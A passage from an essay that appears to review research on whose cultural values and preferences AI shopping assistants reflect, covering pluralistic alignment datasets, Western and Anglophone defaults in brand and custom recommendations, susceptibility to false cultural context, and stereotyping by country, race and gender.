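*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, July 2026) took a cheaper approach, starting with existing answers to a large international survey of values. It used 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the population by sex, age and education. Language models turned each person's answers into realistic questions, each with a reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they wouldn't, producing about 500,000 examples.

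The researchers trained a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries and compared each version's answers with a cultural profile of that country from a different study. The error fell by 15.7 percent for Japan, 27.7 percent for India, and amounts in between for Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Training on Community Alignment instead improved the results moderately for India and not at all for Brazil.

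When evaluators in India and Japan compared replies from the PLURAL model and the untrained model, they chose the PLURAL model's reply as more typical of their country's values about 70 percent of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58 percent, which could have been chance. The researchers had picked questions on which the two models differed most, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The five trained models also retained only about 18 percent of the variation between the countries.

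For a contractualist, PLURAL's more basic limitation is that nobody asked its 2,000 respondents how an assistant should behave. They answered a survey about their lives. If a respondent thought bribery was justifiable, the dataset contains replies that justify bribery. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately leave it to others to decide what to do with such values. Parties to a negotiation can use the dataset to see where they disagree, but it can't replace their agreement.

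### What to do with disagreement

Once people have given their views, a developer still has to combine them, and the method can matter more than the choice of people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities. Raters disagreed about the same reply in 85 percent of cases. Men rated replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated replies 27 percent higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher than white participants did.

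The researchers then trained seven fairly small models on different groups' ratings. Training on women's ratings produced replies with a toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's. Liberals' ratings raised the score for emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with conservatives', and white participants' ratings raised it by 0.046 compared with Black participants'. The treatment of disagreement made a bigger difference:

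| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater, chosen without regard to the others | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than a majority vote did. This may be partly because it gives the model more examples to learn from, and the consensus method probably did poorly because raters agreed on so few replies. But averaging, like a majority vote, reduces each reply to one score, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. If two raters find a reply harmless and a third finds it vile, a majority vote discards the third rater's opinion, while the average moves towards it.

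Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is information developers should keep. Their evidence supports this for toxicity, as scored by another language model. A contractualist would want to know whether people in the minority would find the trained model more acceptable, and the evidence doesn't show that they would.

### A thousand Americans

Critics say that these samples are too small and too skewed to speak for the people affected. Size is the lesser problem. If $n$ people are a random sample and a share $p$ of them support a rule, the margin of error is roughly

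$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the public is evenly divided, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points in a survey of 1,000 people and 10 points in a survey of 100. Either survey would be enough to find out whether a country broadly supports telling shoppers how cloth is made.

Skew in who takes part is harder to fix. Anthropic accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilot participants had submitted confused, off-topic statements without this screening. The screening was a sensible way to get usable answers, but it is poorly suited to hearing from villagers in Langkap. Ali and colleagues' participants came from two rich Western countries.

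Even a perfect sample of the public would contain hardly any batik weavers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could give extra weight, and in some cases a veto, to the people most exposed to a harm. They would, for example, let copyright holders block a use of their work that most users would enjoy. A developer could convene a representative panel of shoppers and a separate panel of small producers, and adopt a ranking rule only if both accepted it. This would cost far more than a survey, but not much for a company that trains frontier models.

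### Rules too bland to use

People with very different outlooks may agree only on rules that hardly anyone would dispute. Anthropic's exercise gives this worry some support. Some participants wanted the AI to put the common good above individual preferences, while others wanted it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support in both groups, so both were left out. But the man in Manila whose grandmother wants a bigger freezer needs an assistant with some view on how to weigh individual preferences against the common good.

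Contractualists can reply that people who disagree about outcomes may still agree on a procedure. A collectivist and an individualist might both accept that the assistant should ask who else has to like the fridge. That rule is specific enough to follow. The Indonesian compromise between custom and intention over wedding envelopes is also specific.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 takes a similar approach. It tells Claude to act in ways that a very wide variety of people could reasonably accept, and adds that this doesn't mean being bland or refusing to take a stance. Anthropic's staff wrote the document, so the model has to judge for itself what people would accept. The agreement is again hypothetical, and its value is limited by how well the model understands people unlike those who trained it.

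An agreed rule can also fail to change how the assistant behaves. Anthropic tested its public model for bias and helpfulness but not for how well it followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. A weaver who had negotiated the rule on reviews would want it tested on actual searches for batik.

### Who writes the questions

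In an essay on a personal website, Bashir objects that Gabriel largely sets aside the question of who controls the procedures. So far, the companies have controlled them. Anthropic and its partner wrote the 21 example statements that participants saw first, and set the criteria for removing others. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that four people, two from each organisation, turned the surviving statements into principles for training. As the vote on rankings showed, controlling the agenda can be enough to decide the result.

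Anthropic's best defence is that it published these choices, including some it regretted. For example, it trained both models on the same prompts and later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have applied to those prompts. Outsiders can criticise a written list of principles much more easily than thousands of raters' unexplained choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes the same point about constitutions in general.

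But companies still hold the power to make these decisions, even when they publish them. Anthropic ran its exercise as research, and OpenAI decided which of the public's disagreements to act on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems, which would mean a company could lose a vote and have to comply. A developer could move in that direction without waiting for legislation by letting an outside body set the questions and promising beforehand to adopt the answers.

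## Whose preferences assistants reflect today

Experiments can show whose preferences an assistant assumes when a shopper doesn't state their own. A neutral default would suit shoppers in Jakarta and Ohio about equally well. Since 2023, researchers have tested the values in models' survey answers, the brands models recommend and the prices they put on a person's time, and none of the tests has found a neutral default. Most point to a Western one, though the results about money are stranger.

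### Survey answers

Atari and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2023. They collected 1,000 answers from an OpenAI model to each question in the World Values Survey and compared the model with 65 countries as if it were another country. Its answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the least similar.

The main test measured how closely the model's answers tracked the average answers in each country, and compared that with a published measure of the country's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 countries with data, the correlation was −0.70, so the model resembled people less in societies that were less like the United States. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance between countries (0.70² = 0.49). But the model's resemblance to a country also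 had a correlation of 0.85 with the country's wealth, so this test can't really separate a default to American answers from a default to the answers of rich countries.

The researchers also asked the model 1,100 times how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mainly described people by personal traits, as Americans tend to, whereas people in many other societies mention their family and social roles. An assistant that describes people this way would ask the engineer about her cousin's tastes before asking about her cousin's parents.

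Later studies agree that models tilt Western but not on exactly where they fall on a cultural map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several from China, with ten questions that social scientists use to place countries on such a map. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten all landed in the self-expression half of the map, which is consistent with a Western tilt. But changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) put models in Catholic Europe when it asked them to answer as a "typical person". These maps are not precise enough to show that a model's values are specifically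 Dutch or Canadian.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested four newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the models how acceptable 150 everyday acts are, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in a particular place, and compared the answers with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second-closest match.

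The default matched real Americans less closely. Depending on the model, the surveyed norms of between 3 and 23 other societies were closer to the default than American norms were. The default therefore reflects how the models represent America, and it may not suit American shoppers either.

### Running shoes and weekend trips

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChoiceEval, a test made of questions people might ask before buying something. It covers ten topics, from hotel chains and laptops to universities and wine regions. For each topic, the researchers described nine kinds of consumer, such as the budget-conscious and the health-minded, and had GPT-4o write 23 questions for each kind, for a total of 2,070.

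The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 every question in a fresh chat. They then used GPT-4o to extract the top five recommendations from each reply, repeated this five times, and kept the five names that came up most often. A person checked the lists for fifteen questions per topic and agreed with all of them.

All three models consistently favoured certain brands, even though the questions came from nine quite different kinds of shopper. Averaged over the ten topics, each model included the brand it named most often in 70 to 76 percent of its answers. Tesla made the top five in about 90 percent of answers about electric cars.

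To measure a tilt towards one region, Rienecker and colleagues counted how many places in the top five went to each region and took the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\ln\frac{n_{\text{US}} + 0.5}{n_{\text{Europe}} + 0.5}$$

The added halves avoid a division by zero. A result of 0 means equal numbers, and a positive one means more American recommendations. The researchers averaged the results over the nine kinds of consumer. For GPT-4o and running shoes the average was 1.48, and since $e^{1.48} \approx 4.4$, the model recommended about 4.4 American brands for every European one. Here are some of the other results, converted in the same way:

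| American recommendations per European one | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Electric cars | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Hotel chains | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Universities | 8.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Weekend getaway cities | 5.5 | 47.5 | 0.4 |

Rienecker and colleagues describe the Chinese model, DeepSeek, as more balanced. That is clearly true for weekend trips, where DeepSeek preferred European cities, but it favoured American universities more strongly than either American model did. The researchers also write that the American models' ratios approach or exceed 7 to 1 in every comparison, but their own figures don't support this.

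A tilt isn't a bias if American products simply lead the market, so the researchers compared the models' choices with market data. Among the ten biggest running-shoe brands, they counted four American, three European and three Asian ones. That is 1.3 American brands for each European one, far below 4.4. This comparison is rough, because the ranking they cite covers all kinds of footwear companies, and a runner may prefer a specialist. They also point out that the Chinese company BYD sells more electric cars than any other maker, yet Tesla was every model's favourite. The models do follow the market to some extent, since the American lead over Asia disappeared in smartphones, where Samsung was the favourite of all three.

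The suggestions for weekend trips are harder to excuse. Gemini's ten most frequent were all American cities, led by Asheville, North Carolina, although the researchers were asking from Sweden. Someone travelling from Stockholm would spend much of the weekend flying.

The study has several limits. It dates from March 2025, all its questions were in English, and none gave the shopper's location. GPT-4o wrote the questions, so they may assume an American shopper in ways nobody noticed. The researchers left out any brand that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of answers. If the smaller brands came from more places than the famous ones, leaving them out would inflate the ratios.

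The questions were also broad, and the assistants had no product listings to compare. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models almost always favour well-known brands when products are otherwise identical, but that this preference disappears once the products differ at all in quality. The American tilt may therefore matter less to a shopper who asks an assistant to compare three specific shoes than to one who asks what to buy.

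*UnWEIRDing LLM Entity Recommendations* (Kumar and Mhatre, 2025) found a similar tilt in later models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked for three examples of each of 44 kinds of thing, such as people, buildings and products, and had GPT-5 identify the country each example came from. They classed 79.8 percent of all answers as WEIRD, and 100 percent of the products. The figure for products was still 90 percent with the most effective of several instructions to give diverse examples. However, a country's score rises with wealth, education and democracy as well as Westernness, so a Japanese car can count as WEIRD. The prompts also asked for examples of products rather than advice on which to buy.

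### Whether English is a good clue

A defender of the American default could argue that if an assistant has to assume one country, the United States is probably the best guess. ChoiceEval's questions were in English and didn't specify a country, and the United States has more native English speakers than any other country.

The harm from a wrong guess depends on the product. Nike sells shoes in most of the world, so a Swede who follows an American list still ends up with decent shoes, and the loss falls mostly on the makers left off the list. With phone contracts, the same shopper may get a recommendation they can't use. Gemini named Verizon in 88 percent of its answers about telecommunication services, and Verizon doesn't sell mobile contracts to Swedish households.

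Even if the United States is the best single guess for where a shopper lives, an assistant that recommends five things shouldn't fill the whole list with American options. Suppose half of the people who ask about phone contracts in English live in the United States, 15 percent in India and 10 percent in Britain. A list of five American networks would be of some use to 50 percent of them. Three American networks, one Indian and one British would give 75 percent at least one they could use, and asking which country the shopper lives in would help everyone.

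The assistant may also have information besides the language of the question, such as the location of the internet connection. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested the logged-out version of ChatGPT in August 2026 through connections in four countries, asking which accounting software a freelancer should use. When the question was asked in Norwegian from Oslo, all six answers named the Norwegian products Fiken, Tripletex and Conta, and none named a global one. When it was asked in English over the same connection, all six named FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave, and only one mentioned Fiken. English questions from Istanbul and Tallinn produced no local product in twelve attempts.

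Lack of information can't fully explain this. In two of the six English answers from Tallinn, ChatGPT noted that the user was in Estonia and that Estonian tax rules favoured locally focused software, then recommended five foreign products. When asked in Turkish from Berlin, it usually recommended German products, described in Turkish. So ChatGPT could use the location, but did so much less when the question was in English. Its default there seems to be products from the English-speaking world, not just the United States. FreshBooks and Wave are Canadian, and Xero, which came up in every English answer from Istanbul, is from New Zealand.

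Żatuchin ran only six trials of each combination and found no such effect for project-management software, where ChatGPT recommended the same global products in every language. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells this kind of measurement to brands. But *The Language Blind Spot* (2026), an earlier and much larger study by the same author, also found that recommendations varied with the language of the question. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity in twelve European languages with questions about 66 brands. Switching from English to a brand's home language raised the share of answers that recommended the brand by 80 percentage points for local brands and 15 points for multinationals.

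If the accounting software example is typical, the engineer could miss the local answer because she writes in English, even when the assistant knows she is in Jakarta. None of these studies covers the strongest models on sale at the end of 2026, but the ChatGPT test is recent enough that the problem probably persists.

### What models write when nobody offers them options

Most surveys give the model a set of answers to choose from, whereas a shopper usually asks an open question. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two formats, using 9,261 situations based on descriptions of customs in 75 countries from a reference site, the Cultural Atlas. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party, and the model has to advise the host what to do with it. The Indonesian custom is to put it aside and open it later.

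In the basic version, the researchers didn't say which country the party was in, then checked how often the advice matched the custom of the country the situation came from. A model can't be expected to guess the country, but a neutral model's advice would match Indonesian custom about as often as Australian custom. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the advice matched for five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) than for the other 70.

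| Model | Free answers | Choice of two options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 23.6 | 11.2 |

Gemma appears to have no English-speaking default on the multiple-choice test, but it has the largest default of the three when it writes its own advice. Multiple-choice surveys like the one Atari and colleagues used may therefore understate the tilt in the advice shoppers get.

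Part of the gap could come from the Cultural Atlas itself, which an Australian broadcaster publishes. Its pages on English-speaking countries may describe general good manners that any model would recommend. But Arif and colleagues also measured how much each model's internal numerical state, just before the answer begins, changed when they named a country. Naming the United States changed it least in all three models, as one would expect if they already behaved as though they were in the United States. All three are fairly small models that anyone can download, and larger commercial ones may behave differently.

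Naming the country cut the gap in free answers to between 7 and 9 points, which supports the pluralists' complaint that only some users have to explain themselves.

### When the context is wrong

Context can also be false. An assistant often looks things up before it answers, and it might find a web page that wrongly says Indonesian hosts open presents on the spot. Arif and colleagues tested the effect of false context by naming the country and then stating the opposite of its real custom.

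When told only the country, the three models gave free answers that matched the real custom 58, 63 and 75 percent of the time. After the false statement, the figures fell to 18, 16 and 43 percent, lower than when the models had no context. When the models had to pick one of two options, all three did worse than chance.

The researchers took cases that Llama and Gemma had answered correctly when given only the country, then blocked the models' internal access to the false sentence. The correct advice came back in 89 percent of Llama's cases and 86 percent of Gemma's. More cultural training data wouldn't fix these errors, because in most of these cases the models already had the knowledge and the false sentence overrode it.

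How authoritative the claim sounded mattered most. When the researchers attributed it to a guide to local customs, the models gave the right advice 5 to 8 percent of the time. When the user expressed some doubt about the claim, accuracy rose to 91 percent for Qwen, 60 percent for Gemma and 43 percent for Llama. This is worrying for shopping, because shops publish many gift guides and have their own reasons for what they include.

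Shoppers outside the English-speaking world also do worse here. The models resisted false claims about the five English-speaking countries 8 to 17 percentage points more often than false claims about other countries, and they were slower to accept true claims about those other countries. When someone described a real custom that differed from the model's default and didn't name the country, the advice followed the custom only 61 to 67 percent of the time. The assistant could therefore still recommend bed linen after the engineer said that wedding guests bring cash.

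After the researchers trained them on examples of false customs, the models gave the right advice 85 to 93 percent of the time despite a false claim, even for countries left out of the training. But they also followed true statements somewhat less often and became less willing to go along with a genuine request from a person in the scenario. A more sceptical assistant will sometimes contradict a person who is right, so a developer has to decide how far an assistant should believe what people say about their own customs.

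### The price of an hour

Many purchases involve a choice between saving money and avoiding inconvenience, such as when a cheaper seller delivers later or a discount requires a trip across town. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, measured how six models make this choice for a user. In one scenario, the user has just arrived at an appointment and can get a refund for waiting longer. The researchers varied the refund from 10 cents to €1,000 to find the amount at which the model was as likely to accept as to refuse, which they called the price of inconvenience.

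The prices for an hour's wait differed enormously between models and, in several cases, between languages:

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

If a shop offered an English-speaking shopper €3 off for staying home an extra hour, Gemini would accept and Claude would refuse. Claude valued a Dutch speaker's hour at five times a Chinese speaker's, while Gemini valued the Chinese speaker's slightly more. Cedro and colleagues considered whether the models were inferring the local cost of living from the language, but concluded that the pattern didn't fit that explanation.

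Other results suggest that the models didn't value anyone's time consistently. Most of them sometimes turned down free money, up to €1,000 for no wait, but did so much less often when asked to reason first. Writing the request in the first person lowered the price Claude put on time from €11.09 to €6.74. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whose valuation of time the models' choices most resemble. All six models are also now old.

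*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared models with people, and again the models disagreed with one another. When offered a fruit basket for $50 at a farmers' market or $45 at a chain store, people chose the market 76 percent of the time. Claude 3 always chose it, while none of the other five models chose it more than 5 percent of the time. The models' tips ranged from 9 percent with GPT-3.5 to 18.9 percent with Gemini 1.5, compared with the 20 percent typical in the United States. This range suggests that the models have not simply absorbed American habits, since their tips would then probably be similar.

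### Closest to Tanzania

*Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, fourteen questions about money from a survey of 53 countries. The questions covered lotteries, losses and waiting for payment. When the researchers grouped countries and models by the pattern of their answers, the models clustered together, and the only country in their cluster was Tanzania.

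The models match Tanzania mainly on attitudes to risk, so the match challenges the view that models reflect Western preferences less directly than it seems to. Eight of the fourteen questions ask how much someone would pay to play or avoid a gamble, and these account for most of the dimension that separates the models and Tanzania from everyone else. The models answered nearly all of them by multiplying the prize or loss by its probability. For a 60 percent chance of $10,000, they would typically pay $6,000, while the median across all the countries and models was $100.

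The models' answers on patience resembled hardly anybody's. They required about $104 in a year to give up $100 now, whereas the overall median was $200. Erdem and Ashok also report that four models valued the future above the present, but their own data don't support this. By their formula, a model's required amount would have to be lower after ten years than after one, and every model's was higher.

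They suggest that the match with Tanzania may come from the East African workers whom AI companies have hired to label data and rate answers. They have no direct evidence for this and say nobody could confirm it without access to the training data. They also think their use of open questions may explain why the models departed from the Western pattern Atari and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. Arif and colleagues' results make that doubtful, because open questions made the models they tested more Anglophone. A simpler explanation is that the models treated the lotteries as arithmetic problems, and the Tanzanian answers happened to follow a similar pattern.

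The other tests found no neutral default, and arithmetic isn't one either, because it doesn't suit everyone equally. Suppose a $500 fridge has a 5 percent chance of breaking down beyond repair after the guarantee ends, and a warranty that covers this costs $40. The expected loss is $25, so an assistant that only compares expected loss with price will advise against the warranty. That is good advice for a shopper who could buy another fridge the same day, but a family in Ohio or Tanzania that would need months to save another $500 might sensibly pay the $40.

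## Whether an assistant can know a shopper's culture without stereotyping

An assistant that follows a shopper's culture has to guess which group she belongs to and then know what people in that group want. It might take the engineer for an American because she writes in English, or correctly guess that she is Indonesian but rely on a stereotype of Indonesians. Even an accurate picture of Indonesians might not describe her.

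### Telling a model which country to answer for

An easy way to test a model's knowledge of a country is to prompt it to answer as someone who lives there, a technique called cultural prompting. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tried this for 107 countries and territories in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. An updated version of the paper covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

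They used a ten-question cultural map like the one in Nguyen and Ahmad's study. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Each model first answered as "an average human being", then as an average human being born and living in a named country. The researchers averaged each model's answers over several wordings of the instruction and measured how far the averages were from the answers of the country's real inhabitants.

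Naming the country usually helped. With GPT-4o, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the three newest models came closer to the survey data for 71 to 81 percent of the places. The table shows GPT-4o's results for Jordan, where naming the country clearly helped, and for the five places where it did the most harm.

| Country or territory | Distance by default | Distance after naming it |
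|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

GPT-4o's default answers almost perfectly matched those of Finns. When someone asked it to answer as a Finn, its answers were as far from those of real Finns as its default answers were from those of the average country. The model seems to have relied on an inaccurate picture of Finland, so a shop that added "the customer is Finnish" to its instructions might have made the advice worse.

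These models are old, and Tao and colleagues warn that survey answers may not predict what a model does in ordinary conversation. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the method on models anyone can download. As before, naming the country helped for many countries, and software that searches for better instructions improved the match further in several tests.

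### How much depends on the test

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such tests measure a stable property of a model. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model seemed to resemble.

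The models were also unstable outside surveys, when they judged pairs of job application letters that differed in tone, such as one individualist and one collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the models' preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. A shopping assistant that reasons before it answers may therefore favour different values from those it showed when tested without reasoning.

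Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. GPT-4o showed such preferences when it had to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison.

In their test of cultural prompting, the models matched people's answers poorly. With one published prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An optimised prompt with worked examples cut this to 1.94 times. On those figures, a shop in Jakarta would learn more about its customers from a survey of Nigerians than from a model prompted to answer as an Indonesian.

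This result appears to contradict Tao and colleagues' finding, perhaps because the two teams measured distance differently. Tao and colleagues reduced ten answers to two coordinates, so errors on individual questions could cancel out. Khan and colleagues compared the answers question by question. A country's score is an average over many people and usually falls between the answer options, but the model has to pick one option, so it would usually miss the average, as a real Indonesian would miss Indonesia's. The first method probably understates the models' errors, and the second probably exaggerates them.

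The style of the conversation also matters, though less clearly. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, asked GPT-4o to answer 72 two-option questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. It either picked an option, reasoned before picking, or gave its opinion in a setting such as a blog post or a radio interview. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with people's answers, the Chinese score was 0.60 for picking, 0.68 for reasoning first and 0.65 for the open settings. The three styles ranked in the same order for all four countries. Bravansky and colleagues call the variation significant, but the uncertainty ranges for the three styles overlap in every country.

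In the open settings, between 29 and 40 percent of GPT-4o's answers took no side that the researchers could classify, and the scores exclude those answers. The scores for open questions therefore cover only the answers that resembled a survey response. This matters for shopping because shoppers mostly ask open questions, and an answer that takes no side can still recommend a product.

Models may still know something about cultures, and Khan and colleagues say that cultural tests aren't worthless. They recommend that researchers commit to a method before seeing the results and then try to disprove their own findings. A retailer could do the same by writing down what good advice for Indonesian wedding guests would contain, then asking the assistant for that advice in twenty different ways.

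### Moral values outside the West

Some of the models' errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out over many shoppers as random errors partly would. The psychologists Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari show this in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2026). They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about right and wrong, then compared these estimates with the answers of 90,802 people.

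The questionnaire covers six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models overestimated how much people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia care about morality overall, and underestimated it for Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Purity, which concerns sanctity and avoiding degradation, was among the values the models underestimated most. An assistant that underestimates purity might recommend second-hand cookware to a family that cares strongly about what the previous owner cooked in it.

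The researchers also checked whether using English had caused the models' errors. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. Vicario and Bilancini (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, likewise found that a model's moral judgments changed with the language but did not reproduce the differences between countries. Żatuchin's experiments showed that using the right language can bring up local products, so a shopper who switches to Indonesian may get a better list of shops, but the assistant may still misjudge those shops' customers.

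The main survey ran online, so its participants may be more educated and more connected to the wider world than their neighbours. The models were also old. A broader comparison suggests that better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models on moral questions from an international survey, and the best reached a correlation of about 0.90 with people's answers. But the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest.

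Models also represent some people within a country more accurately than others. *Implicit bias in digital health* reports that they reproduced the health attitudes of internet users, and of richer and better-educated people, more faithfully than those of other people. If the same holds for shopping, a model's picture of a typical Indonesian will fit someone in Jakarta better than someone who has had to match 50 kilos of rice.

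### A correct average and a single shopper

A model that got every national average exactly right would score perfectly on the map that Tao and colleagues used, but it could still be wrong about what the person asking about a fridge wants.

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018) covers patience, among other traits, in representative samples of nearly 80,000 people in 76 countries. Patience was measured partly by whether people would rather have money today or a larger sum in 12 months. The difference in average patience was statistically significant for 83 percent of all possible pairs of countries. But only 13.5 percent of the variation among individuals was between countries, and the rest was among people in the same country.

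Patience affects purchases such as an efficient fridge that costs more now and saves electricity for years. Imagine that an assistant knows the exact average for a shopper's country and nothing else about him. If his country is more patient than the world average, it assumes that he is too. Let $\rho$ be the share of variation that lies between countries. If national averages and the people around them both follow bell curves, the assistant will be right with probability

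$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.135$ this is 0.62, when tossing a coin would give 0.50. The study's other traits do no better:

| Trait | Variation between countries | Correct guesses from the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 62% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 61% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | 61% |
| Willingness to take risks | 9.0% | 60% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 59% |
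| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 59% |

Perfect knowledge of national patience would therefore exceed the 53 percent needed for tailoring to help on average in the earlier two-group example, but fall well short of the 80 percent needed to protect the smaller group.

People answer the same question differently on different days. This measurement error inflates the variation within countries and makes a shopper's country look somewhat less informative than it is. The study allows for this and concludes that the true share of variation between countries is very unlikely to exceed 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, the assistant would be right only 75 percent of the time.

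Large gaps between regions don't make region a reliable guide to an individual's preferences either. The widest regional gap in patience, between South America and the group made up of the United States, Canada and Australia, is 0.94 standard deviations. By the same bell-curve reasoning, a randomly chosen South American would still be more patient than a randomly chosen person from the other group about one time in four.

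Research on values in general supports the same conclusion. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three large sets of surveys and found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values seemed to be shared by members of a culture but not by outsiders. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* reports that people's everyday examples of a value usually vary more within a country than between countries.

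An assistant that knows where a shopper lives can infer local wedding customs with some confidence, but it has much less reason to conclude that the shopper is thrifty, deferential or afraid of risk. In Langkap, the notebook records what everybody gives, regardless of how patient or trusting they are. Plug sockets and clothing sizes vary almost entirely between countries, so a shopper's location tells the assistant most of what it needs to know about them.

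### Guessing who is shopping

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows the shopper's country. Usually it has to guess from her language, location, name or earlier conversations, and wrong guesses lower its already low accuracy. If it guesses the right country for 80 percent of shoppers and a wrong guess provides no useful information, its accuracy on patience drops from 62 percent to about 60.

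An assistant may guess a shopper's ethnicity or gender rather than their country, and those labels strongly affect what a model recommends. Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to suggest ten products for each of 15 groups (five racial categories by three genders) and collected 15 lists per group. Words such as "hair", "oil" and "beard" distinguished the lists for Black people, and "rice", "tea" and "facial" distinguished those for Asian people. Headphones, smartwatches and reusable water bottles distinguished the lists for White people.

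The researchers then deleted the words that named a race or gender and trained a simple classifier on what was left. The classifier could still distinguish a minority group's lists from white people's with 98 percent accuracy. The results for gender were much less consistent.

The prompt invited this by requiring GPT-4o to explain why each product would suit the group in question, and almost any explanation of why a water bottle suits Asian women will be foolish. Xu and colleagues also had no data on what members of these groups want, so they can't separate a stereotype from useful tailoring. Many Black shoppers do have trouble finding products made for their hair. Using that knowledge does no harm when a shopper asks about hair, but when she asks for a birthday present for herself, she may be shown hair products and never see the headphones.

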